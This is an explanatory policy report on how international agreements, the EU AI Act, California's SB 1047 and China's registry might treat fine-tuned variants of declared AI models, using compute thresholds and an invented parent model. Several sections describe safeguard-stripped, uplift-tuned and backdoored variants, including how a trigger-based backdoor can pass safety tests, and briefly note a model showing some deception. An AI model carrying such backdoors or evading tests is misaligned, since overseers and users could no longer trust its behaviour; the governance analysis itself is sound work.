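# Whether a fine-tuned variant of a declared AI model needs its own declaration under an international agreement

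## Declared models, their variants and what is at stake in calling one new

An agreement between states to limit the risks of artificial intelligence could require them, or the companies they host, to declare their strongest AI models. A declaration is a formal report to the other parties, or to a treaty body, that a model exists and what it is. But models can change after they are declared. Developers keep training their own models, and anyone else who has a copy can train it too, often with a tiny share of the computing power used for the original. The altered copy may answer requests that the original refused, contain more knowledge about building a weapon, or carry a hidden trigger that only its maker knows about. Drafters therefore have to decide how to treat a variant (the altered model) when only its parent (the model it came from) has been declared.

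An agreement can treat a fine-tuned variant in four main ways. The variant can inherit its parent's status. It can count as new once the alteration uses more than a set amount of computing, or once its behaviour or risk changes. Or the agreement can require a declaration for every hazardous variant, however small the change. The choice depends on how little it takes to change a model and how much of the change an inspector could see.

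The question still concerns only drafts, since no treaty in force in December 2026 obliges anyone to declare an AI model. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. It provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A US executive order of June encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order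 after postponement last month*, 2026), but it creates no duty towards other states. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The passages of their two statements that appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contain nothing about declaring models. The dialogue came about as close as it has to the subject in November, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit later that month, Bessent described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control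 of military SI*.

Researchers have proposed going further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text with commentary, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants states to halt the development of superintelligent AI until it is safe. The draft would require states to report large training runs before they start, but Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Finke (2026) uses their cap on training computation as a working assumption in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such an agreement might end.

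### Weights, training and safeguards

A large language model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Current frontier models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, which determine what the model produces for any given input. A computer sets the weights through training. It feeds text through the model in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word), measures the error in the model's prediction, and adjusts the weights to make the next error smaller. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

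Pre-training is the first large training run and covers trillions of tokens. All later training is post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, usually on far less data. Fine-tuning uses the same mechanism as pre-training, but with fewer steps and a narrower purpose. Scher and colleagues accordingly define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and they list fine-tuning alongside pre-training and reinforcement learning.

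Developers build safeguards into a model's weights and into the software around the model, and a drafter needs to distinguish the two. During post-training, a developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, such as requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, until it learns to refuse them. Any copy of the weights keeps these refusals, though further training can override them. The safeguard in the surrounding software is a separate filter that reads what users ask or what the model answers and blocks or diverts whatever it flags. This filter runs on the developer's servers, so someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it.

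Anthropic's launch of June 2026 shows that safeguards alone can distinguish two versions of a model. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, sends a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic says these safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. It describes Claude Mythos 5, which goes to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. According to Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, the safeguard layer is a configuration that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from the weights.

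So the step from Fable to Mythos needs no training. A rule based only on training computation would not cover it, and neither would Scher and colleagues' definition, which applies only to processes that optimise parameters. If altering the safeguards is enough to make a variant, Mythos 5 is one, even though its weights are unchanged.

### Three kinds of variant and the people who make them

A safeguard-stripped variant no longer refuses requests that its parent was trained to refuse. An uplift-tuned variant has had extra training that makes it more capable than its parent in a hazardous field, such as virology or hacking. A backdoored variant behaves like its parent unless its input contains a particular trigger, such as a date or an odd phrase.

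Outsiders make stripped variants in large numbers wherever developers publish weights. In a 2025 study summarised in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 "uncensored" models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The top 5% of producers made 60% of the models, which would help an enforcer, but the other 40% came from a very large number of people. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, gathered 17,104 candidate text models by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of mainstream models. Probably few of the parent models in either collection would be strong enough for an agreement to list, but the practice is plainly routine. The motives are also mixed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found both malware generators and sexual content generators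 running on these models.

Developers also make variants of their own models, for reasons few people would object to. In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, which SiliconANGLE describes as a fine-tuned variant of GPT-5.4 for defensive security work (*OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros*, 2026). OpenAI says that it tuned the model for additional cyber capabilities and to refuse fewer legitimate security tasks, and it offers the model to customers in the highest tiers of a vetting programme. One added capability is reverse engineering of compiled software, which lets a defender look for weaknesses in a program but would also be useful to an attacker. The product is both partly stripped and uplift-tuned, and drafters should expect real variants to mix these categories.

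Safety researchers also remove models' safeguards to measure how easily it can be done, and plant backdoors to test whether anyone can detect them. The other plausible sources of a backdoor are a disloyal employee or an intelligence service, and neither would declare it voluntarily.

A developer can also make a dangerous variant without intending to. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another actor's model, and they trace the added risk to better capabilities and weaker safety features. Either can happen by accident. A company that improves a model's biology capabilities for drug research also improves them for other uses of biology.

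### An invented parent and its variants

In an invented example, a state declares a model with 200 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 20 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to run the token through the model and four to work out the corrections. (The rule assumes that every parameter works on every token, which is not true of all designs.) Training the parent model therefore took 6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13), or about 2.4×10^25 FLOP. That is roughly five times the figure Scher and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and it is above the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

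Three different people then fine-tune copies of it, at the same cost per token.

| Invented model | Training tokens | FLOP | Share of the parent's computation | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 20 trillion | 2.4×10^25 | all | about 48 years |
| Safeguard-stripped variant | 10 million | 1.2×10^19 | one two-millionth | about 13 minutes |
| Uplift-tuned variant | 1 billion | 1.2×10^21 | one twenty-thousandth | about 21 hours |
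| Backdoored variant | 5 million | 6×10^18 | one four-millionth | about 6 minutes |

The times follow from Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. These times leave out memory limits, data preparation and failed attempts, so a real project would take longer, but it would still take far less effort than building the parent model.

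Scher and colleagues' draft would allow all three variants without oversight or approval, because it requires a party to report a training run in advance only if the run exceeds 10^22 FLOP. The uplift-tuned variant is below that threshold by a factor of about eight, and the stripped and backdoored ones by factors of about 800 and 1,700. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They accept that people will go on using models whose weights are already public, and aim only to prevent large modifications to them. A drafter who worries about misuse of today's models would need a different threshold or a rule that isn't based on a threshold.

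### Coverage, clearance and the duty to declare

Asking whether a variant is "new" combines three questions. The first is coverage, or whether the agreement's rules apply to the variant. The second is whether the variant keeps its parent's clearance or needs its own. A model has clearance when its owner has declared it, assessors have examined it, and the parties allow someone to hold or use it on stated terms. The third question is who must make any declaration that is due.

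Existing proposals treat declaring a model and assessing it as separate duties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, lists disclosing frontier models and regularly testing them for risks to international security as separate hypothetical rules. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a party reports a large training run, and inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve it in writing. If monitoring later finds worrying capabilities, the treaty body can order a pause. The paused run loses its approval, but the agreement still covers it.

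The same split resolves much of the difficulty with the stripped variant. Suppose that assessors cleared the invented parent for public use because it refused, in their tests, to help with nerve agents. Thirteen minutes of fine-tuning then remove the refusals but leave the knowledge. If the variant lost coverage as a result, anyone could take a model out of the agreement by altering it slightly, and any rules the agreement had on guarding or transferring weights would stop applying to the more dangerous copy. So the variant should inherit coverage. It can hardly inherit clearance, because the assessors based that on refusals that no longer happen. The uplift-tuned variant should also inherit coverage but not clearance, because the assessors relied on a measurement of the parent's skill that is now out of date.

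The backdoored variant is worse because it will pass every test that the parent passed unless the testers happen to find the trigger, so the old evidence still looks good. A rule that tied clearance to the exact file of weights would automatically remove it from the backdoored copy, but also from a copy tuned to write tax letters in Danish. Harmless variants of that sort almost certainly far outnumber the dangerous ones.

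How much it matters whether a variant counts as new depends on how burdensome a declaration is. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP, and inspectors must be physically present at the facility to give their approval. That may be reasonable for a run that fills a data centre for months. For a six-minute run, it is absurd if the resulting model writes tax letters, but a small burden relative to the danger if the run gives a saboteur a backdoor. The drafter has to write the rule without knowing what a given run will produce. Often the modifier will not know the risk in advance either, since, as Scher and colleagues say, no one can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it.

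Under the draft, each state party reports the runs that take place within its jurisdiction. That would work well enough for GPT-5.4-Cyber, since one company made both the parent and the variant. But suppose the developer of the invented parent publishes its weights, and a graduate student in another country removes the model's safeguards. The developer's state knows a good deal about the parent but may never hear of the variant. The student's state has authority over the student, who may know almost nothing about how the parent was made.

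Williams and colleagues describe the same gap in domestic regulation. Downstream modifiers may lack the access or information to identify the risks they create, and the original developer is unlikely to foresee every modification. They expect that original developers will need to have duties, and would add targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Under the EU AI Act, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, which implies that a modifier could take on a provider's duties, though Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects this to apply to very few modifiers. An international agreement has a further gap. If the student lives in a country that never joined, no party has a duty to declare the variant, and the best chance to control it passed when the developer published the weights.

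## One declaration for the whole model family

Under the simplest rule, a variant needs no declaration of its own. The developer declares the parent model once, and the treaty body's file on the parent also covers every later variant.

Supporters of this rule can argue on technical grounds that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the parent already had. The invented uplift-tuned variant saw 1 billion tokens during fine-tuning, while its parent had already seen 20 trillion, so on this argument the variant must have got most of its knowledge of biology from the parent. Assessors who had examined the parent thoroughly would then know most of what its variants could do. But the token ratio doesn't prove this, because a small, well-chosen dataset may supply the step that the parent was missing. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's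 Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases from legal practice in which institutions fine-tuned open-weight models on fairly small datasets and quickly got a material change in capabilities. These are observations, not experiments, but they are a reason not to base the whole rule on the technical argument.

The argument from enforcement is stronger. Inspectors have a good chance of finding whoever builds the invented parent model, because that takes a data centre and months of work, whereas removing its safeguards takes 16 chips and 13 minutes. Williams and colleagues think it sensible to begin with the original developers, who are generally well resourced and able to take effective measures. Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, live all over the world and are growing in number, so regulating them directly could greatly expand the regime. Under the paper's "regulate upstream" option,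 the law would hold the original developer responsible for the risk of later changes, for example by requiring it to build in safeguards and limit what modifications others can make. This suits a developer that sells fine-tuning on its own servers, since it can screen the training data, but a developer that has published the weights has much less control over modifications.

One declaration per family would also keep the paperwork manageable. If each variant needed its own, the 8,608 uncensored models Sokhansanj counted would all need declarations, assuming their parent models were on the list. That count includes only variants whose makers advertised them.

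### The European Union's lifecycle rule

The EU has adopted part of this rule. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), which interpret the AI Act, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider (the party that places the model on the market), or by someone acting on its behalf, such as a fine-tuning contractor, is part of the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after the model goes on the market. Changes by anyone else fall under a separate test based on how much computing the change used.

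Developers now make models by distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) and merging the weights of several models. The European Commission concludes that these methods make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so it defines "model" broadly. A treaty that copied this approach would still need a rule for merged models, which can combine models from two different families.

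The provider's duties continue after the first release, even when the whole family is treated as one model. The provider must keep its technical documentation up to date and must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The notification is short and mainly has to give the estimated training computation, to two significant figures, and describe how the provider estimated it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, by comparison, would require all the training code and data.

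The EU rule also counts all the computing that a provider uses on one model over time. A provider that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP must keep tracking the total throughout the model's lifecycle and notify the Commission if it reaches that figure. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and adds 2×10^24 of reinforcement learning a year later. Neither run reaches the threshold alone, but together they total 1.1×10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

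The European Commission had first proposed a stricter rule in April 2025. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". Another large pre-training run always produced a distinct model. A developer's changes to its own model could also produce one if they used more than a third of the computing that had brought the model under the rules. For the systemic-risk duties, the changes also had to alter the systemic risk significantly, which the draft presumed they did above roughly 3×10^24 FLOP. A distinct model needed its own documentation, training-data summary and risk assessment, while a new version needed only updates, though it might warrant a fresh assessment.

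The July text dropped this test for the original provider and kept a compute test for outsiders. If a provider now updates its released systemic-risk model with 5×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the update is part of the existing model's lifecycle, whereas in April it would presumably have created a distinct model.

The drawback of the change is that no amount of further training by the provider produces a new model. A family that starts with one pre-training run could continue for years, even if the later training used more computing than that first run. The European Commission warned in the draft that the focus on the large pre-training run was especially likely to change as the technology evolved. The EU can adapt because the guidelines aren't binding and the Commission can revise them. Treaty parties would find it harder to amend a definition they had all ratified.

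The EU regime reopens a settled decision in only one case. A provider whose model passes the compute threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify the Commission again when any fact behind that decision changes substantially. A treaty could adopt this condition nearly unchanged, because it ties clearance to the evidence for it while letting one declaration cover the whole model family.

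### California's "covered model derivative"

California nearly wrote a wider definition of the model family into law. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The invented parent would have been too small by a factor of about four. The bill also defined four categories of "covered model derivative".

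| Category in the bill | An example |
|---|---|
| An unmodified copy of a covered model | Published weights that a university downloads |
| A copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning | A copy whose operator has switched off a safety filter |
| A fine-tuned copy, below the compute limit for a new covered model, whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million | A company's large specialised version for drug research |
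| A copy combined with other software | A copy inside a programming tool |

The second category fills the gap in Scher and colleagues' definition of training that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 expose. Under the bill, removing safeguards was a post-training modification, as was giving the model new tools or data, so an operator could make a derivative without training anything.

Read literally, the third category leaves out nearly all fine-tuning, because its minimum cost is $10 million. The invented stripped variant takes about 3.4 chip-hours to make, which is $7 at an assumed price of $2 an hour, and the uplift-tuned variant costs around $670. Putting both in the fourth category, on the grounds that nobody runs a model without other software, would make the other categories pointless. The cost condition was probably a drafting mistake. Foley (2024), a law firm's summary of the July version, describes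 the category as all copies with less fine-tuning than the compute limit, and mentions no minimum cost. A treaty drafter should watch for the same mistake, because a phrase that belongs in the definition of a new model can exclude nearly all variants when it is used in the definition of a variant.

The bill placed the duties on the original developer. Only someone who trained a covered model, or fine-tuned one beyond the limits, counted as a developer. According to the fuller text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the developer had to take reasonable care, before release, to put safeguards in place against critical harm from the model and its derivatives. Critical harm included mass casualties from biological weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer couldn't release the model if there was an unreasonable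 risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on the bill, gives the example of someone who starts from Meta's Llama-3 400B, in which case Meta remains responsible for safety.

Other duties covered only the derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer had to be able to shut these down and had to report safety incidents involving them, but it didn't have to track down copies that other people held. So the developer was responsible at release for what others might foreseeably do with the model, and afterwards only for the derivatives it still controlled. That division seems fair, and it would make the decision to publish weights the point where developers face the most pressure.

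### China's filing and registration

China already operates a registry with two tracks, although it lists services rather than models. Generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through one of the tracks. Services on the main track file with the national internet regulator. An application that directly calls an already filed model, through a programming interface or by other means, only registers with the regulator's local office. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 national filings and 435 local registrations at the end of 2025, up from the 611 and 306 that GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) gave two months earlier.

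A service built on a filed model gets lighter treatment. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, AppInChina's guide for foreign companies, says that a product that directly uses a filed model will probably need only registration.

Fine-tuned models seem to be treated differently, though the evidence is thin. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), a compliance firm's guide, says that anyone who has significantly modified the underlying model must complete the full filing, with provincial and national review over three to six months. If that is right, Chinese practice lets the parent model's filing cover an application as long as nobody significantly modifies the parent. What counts as significant may well depend on the official handling the case, since ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the procedures as poorly formalised and constantly changing.

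The registry also has a different purpose from an arms-control declaration. A Chinese safety standard that supports the filing system is aimed mainly at services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A laboratory that fine-tuned a model on virology for its own staff would presumably not have to appear on either list.

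### One system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic already documents its strongest models by family. Its June *System Card* (2026), a public report on a model's tests and risks, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share weights. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, without the safeguards, to measure underlying capabilities, and Fable 5 to see what ordinary users would encounter. Its September *System Card* (2026) pairs Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same way.

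In the June card, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 without safeguards as having reached its CB-1 level, which concerns the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, which concerns novel ones, but says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also thinks the version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

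The hacking results make the strongest case for a shared declaration. Mythos 5 scores far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 answers such requests in its place. An assessor who tested only Fable 5 would in effect be measuring Opus 4.8. A separate declaration for Fable 5 could therefore be accurate and still omit the most important fact about its weights, which is that they are capable of the hacking Mythos 5 can do.

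A single declaration also saves work where the safeguards make little difference. Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. Under one declaration, a treaty body could approve the model on two sets of terms, with filters for general use and without them for a short list of vetted organisations.

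Shared status can also harm users. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that users lost access to both versions on 12 June, three days after the card's date, following a US export-control directive. If a treaty body suspended a whole family because of its most dangerous member, users of the safest member would lose access too.

But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an easy case, because one company controls both and only the safeguards differ. Testing Mythos 5 also isn't the same as testing the most dangerous model someone could make from its weights. Anthropic used substantial post-training to give the model the values Anthropic wants, and a thief with the weights could try to remove those values through further training.

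### A clean parent as cover

The obvious objection to a family rule is that a harmless parent's declaration could cover a dangerous variant. A state that wanted a model for attacking power grids could have a developer declare an ordinary parent, let the assessors clear it, and then train a copy for another month on exploits. Under the simplest version of the rule, the parent's declaration and clearance would also apply to the copy. The EU's requirement for continuous assessment would help against a careless company, but the provider carries out that assessment itself, so a treaty that copied it would rely on the party hiding the variant to update the file.

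Supporters of the family rule have a good reply, which is to make the first assessment much more demanding. Assessors would test what someone could turn the parent model into. They would switch off the filters, train away the refusals, fine-tune the model on the best data they could get in each hazardous field, give it tools, and record the highest score. The parent's clearance would depend on that score, and a variant could inherit the clearance because the assessors had already tested a version at least as dangerous.

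Parts of this reply already appear in laws or draft laws. An earlier version of SB 1047 counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The weaker version that passed let developers take safeguards into account "as appropriate", but still required them to describe in detail how their tests dealt with later modifications. In the EU, the European Commission won't take a model off the systemic-risk list because of its safeguards. The classification depends on what the model could do, though a provider may count safeguards towards its duty to reduce the risk.

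The reply's strength depends on whether assessors have the same data and methods as the people who later modify the model. A military virology laboratory is unlikely to share its data with foreign inspectors, and fine-tuning methods will improve after the test. SB 1047 would have required developers to re-evaluate capabilities and safeguards every year, which is a reasonable remedy while the developer still holds the only copy. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, even if a new test shows that clearing the model was a mistake.

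A sensible clearance would therefore state its limits. For example, it might cover any variant made with up to 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning on public data, if the assessors had tested that much fine-tuning themselves. A variant that exceeded those limits would need a new assessment but could stay in the same file.

The first assessment could also be too strict. If assessors judge every parent model by its worst possible descendant, they may refuse to clear any strong open-weight model, including those that people would mostly use for harmless work. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that if original developers bear all the duties, they may become overly restrictive and stifle innovation. They add that a regulator may then be unable to intervene directly when the original developer's measures fail.

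This last difficulty is worse between countries. California could have taken Meta to court over a derivative of Llama. Under a treaty, a country whose company had published a model would have to answer for variants made in places where it has no police or inspectors, and few governments would agree to that. They might accept responsibility for the decision to publish and for honestly reporting the worst their own tests had found.

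### What the rule does to the three variants

A family rule works best for variants whose safeguards have been stripped. Such a variant can't inherit a clearance that rested on the parent's refusals. It can inherit one if the assessors had already trained the refusals away and still found the model acceptable, and then nobody needs to file anything after the 13 minutes of work it takes to strip the safeguards. Who modified the model matters less here than under the EU's rule, which would put the developer's own stripped copy in the family but apply the separate test for outsiders to a graduate student's copy.

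For the uplift-tuned variant, the result depends on the fine-tuning data. Assessors could have tried tuning the parent on a billion tokens of published virology papers. If a modifier used unpublished laboratory results, the parent's score is weak evidence about the variant. The variant should then stay in the family file but lose the old clearance.

The rule fails for backdoored variants. Worst-case testing measures the most a model can do for someone who wants to misuse it, so it can miss a backdoor, which changes what the model does to people who trust it. A treaty body could ask the developer to list in the family file every version it makes. This would give an honest developer some protection, because an unlisted copy would stand out. But if a disloyal employee altered a version before the developer listed it, the parent's clearance would also cover the backdoored copy.

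## A new declaration above a compute threshold

The family rule sets no limit on how far a variant can move from its parent. A drafter can add one by setting a threshold for the compute used to make the change. Variants below the threshold stay in the parent's file, and anyone who makes a variant above it must declare a new model. The EU applies such a rule to those who modify someone else's model, California's SB 1047 contained one, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would apply one to all further training. The highest of these thresholds is 3,000 times the lowest, mainly because the drafters had different concerns.

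### The European Union's one-third rule

According to a recital of the AI Act, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one. The Act doesn't specify how large the change must be. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Act also doesn't specify who is then responsible for compliance. The European Commission answered both questions in its guidelines of July 2025. A downstream modifier (someone who is neither the original provider nor acting on its behalf) becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission says this is in line with EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

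Few modifiers could apply that test confidently, so the guidelines add an "indicative criterion". The Commission treats a modifier as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the hypothetical parent model, trained with 2.4×10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 8×10^24 FLOP.

The Commission chose a ratio so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Training and fine-tuning take the same compute per parameter and token, so the number of parameters cancels out of the ratio. A modifier therefore crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For the invented parent, that is about 6.7 trillion tokens, while the maker of the uplift-tuned variant used 1 billion.

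Developers often keep their training figures secret, and the guidelines provide fallback thresholds for a modifier who can't be expected to know the parent's compute and can't estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) if the parent is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model. The second figure is based on 10^23 because the Commission generally regards models above that level as general-purpose.

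The fallback values can be much stricter than the main criterion. Suppose a company adds 5×10^24 FLOP to the invented parent. If the company knows the parent's compute, the modification is below the threshold of 8×10^24 and the company has no duties as a provider. If it has no means of knowing, the modification is above the fallback value and the company has those duties. The gap is wider for a parent just below the systemic-risk level. If that parent took 9×10^24 FLOP to train, the main threshold is a third of that, or 3×10^24, which is 90 times the fallback value for an ordinary model. Companies making large modifications therefore have good reason to find out the parent's compute, which is a useful side effect.

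The guidelines also specify what to count. When a systemic-risk model is involved, the total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even discarded samples. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a "teacher" model whose answers the new model learns from. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a modifier who honestly reported 7.7×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold for the hypothetical parent model, might have used 10^25.

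### The duties that follow, and why few modifiers have them

If the parent is an ordinary general-purpose model, a modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties. It must document the change, adopt a copyright policy for the data it used and publish a summary of that data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The modifier is not expected to document the parent. If it releases the variant under a free and open-source licence, it may not need the technical documentation either.

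The duties are much heavier when the parent is a systemic-risk model, because the Commission presumes that the variant also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its servers from attack. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, so below the one-third threshold the EU relies on something close to a family rule.

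The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking", but it expects the number to grow as modifiers use more compute. In a separate FAQ, it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that the high threshold excludes most people who fine-tune. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) supports this, reporting that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The invented uplift-tuned variant used 0.005%.

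It isn't clear whether a small modification with a large effect on risk makes the modifier a provider. Read strictly, the legal test is about the effect, and the one-third figure is only an indicator of it. The guidelines also say that each case needs its own assessment. The Commission could then treat the maker of the uplift-tuned variant as a provider if the variant turned out to be much better at virology. But the FAQ treats the threshold as the rule itself. The guidelines also state that a model below the compute figure can exceptionally qualify as a general-purpose model, but their passage on modifiers contains no such exception. A modifier could therefore reasonably argue that it can rely on the one-third figure.

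The rule also seems to leave a gap between the original provider and the modifier. Under the lifecycle rule, a provider that adds 2×10^24 FLOP to its own model of 9×10^24 must notify the Commission. If an outsider adds the same amount, the resulting model is the same, but the outsider is below its own threshold of 3×10^24 and the original provider doesn't have to count other people's training. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative if it knew the model existed.

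The EU rules have two further limits that would matter in a treaty. First, a provider is someone who places a model on the EU market, so a laboratory that trained a dangerous variant and kept it for its own research might never become one, however much computing it used. Second, when a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the guidelines suggest that whoever controls the weights may count as the modifier. That would often be the developer, and the variant would then remain part of the existing model.

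### Revisions and enforcement in 2026

The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the one-third rule. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, mentions no change to the treatment of modifiers. It dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but these are probably mistakes rather than signs of a new edition. At the start of May 2026, the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still showed only the original publication date, 18 July 2025.

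The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and monitoring, and the other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

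Nobody seems to have reported a case that tests the one-third rule, and one may not come soon. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a newer FAQ in which the AI Office expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fall short. According to the same summary, a modifier's duties may depend on how much control it has over the resulting system as well as on how much it changes the model. If the AI Office develops that idea, compute may matter less in practice than the guidelines suggest.

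### Pistillo and Villalobos's 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos start from a different problem, a gap in a 2023 US executive order that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations but didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could therefore train a model to just below the threshold, then continue training it and call that fine-tuning.

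Counting all fine-tuning would close this loophole, but Pistillo and Villalobos think that would be undesirable and hard to enforce. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos want to separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining, and look for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model better in general.

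Their answer comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates the compute used in training to a model's average error in predicting text (its loss). They take the law from the 2022 *Chinchilla* paper, with loss proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They estimate that loss varies by about 1% by chance, so an improvement has to be about 2% for anyone to be 95% sure it is real. Reducing loss by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

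Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards the reporting threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Suppose a developer trained a model with 9×10^25 operations. Fine-tuning it with another 1.4×10^25 exceeds 15%, so the developer has to report because the total, 1.04×10^26, is above the 10^26 threshold. If the fine-tuning used 1.2×10^25, the developer wouldn't have to report, even though the total would still be above 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos would also require developers to notify the authorities when they pass 15%, and this requirement could work as a rule for variants.

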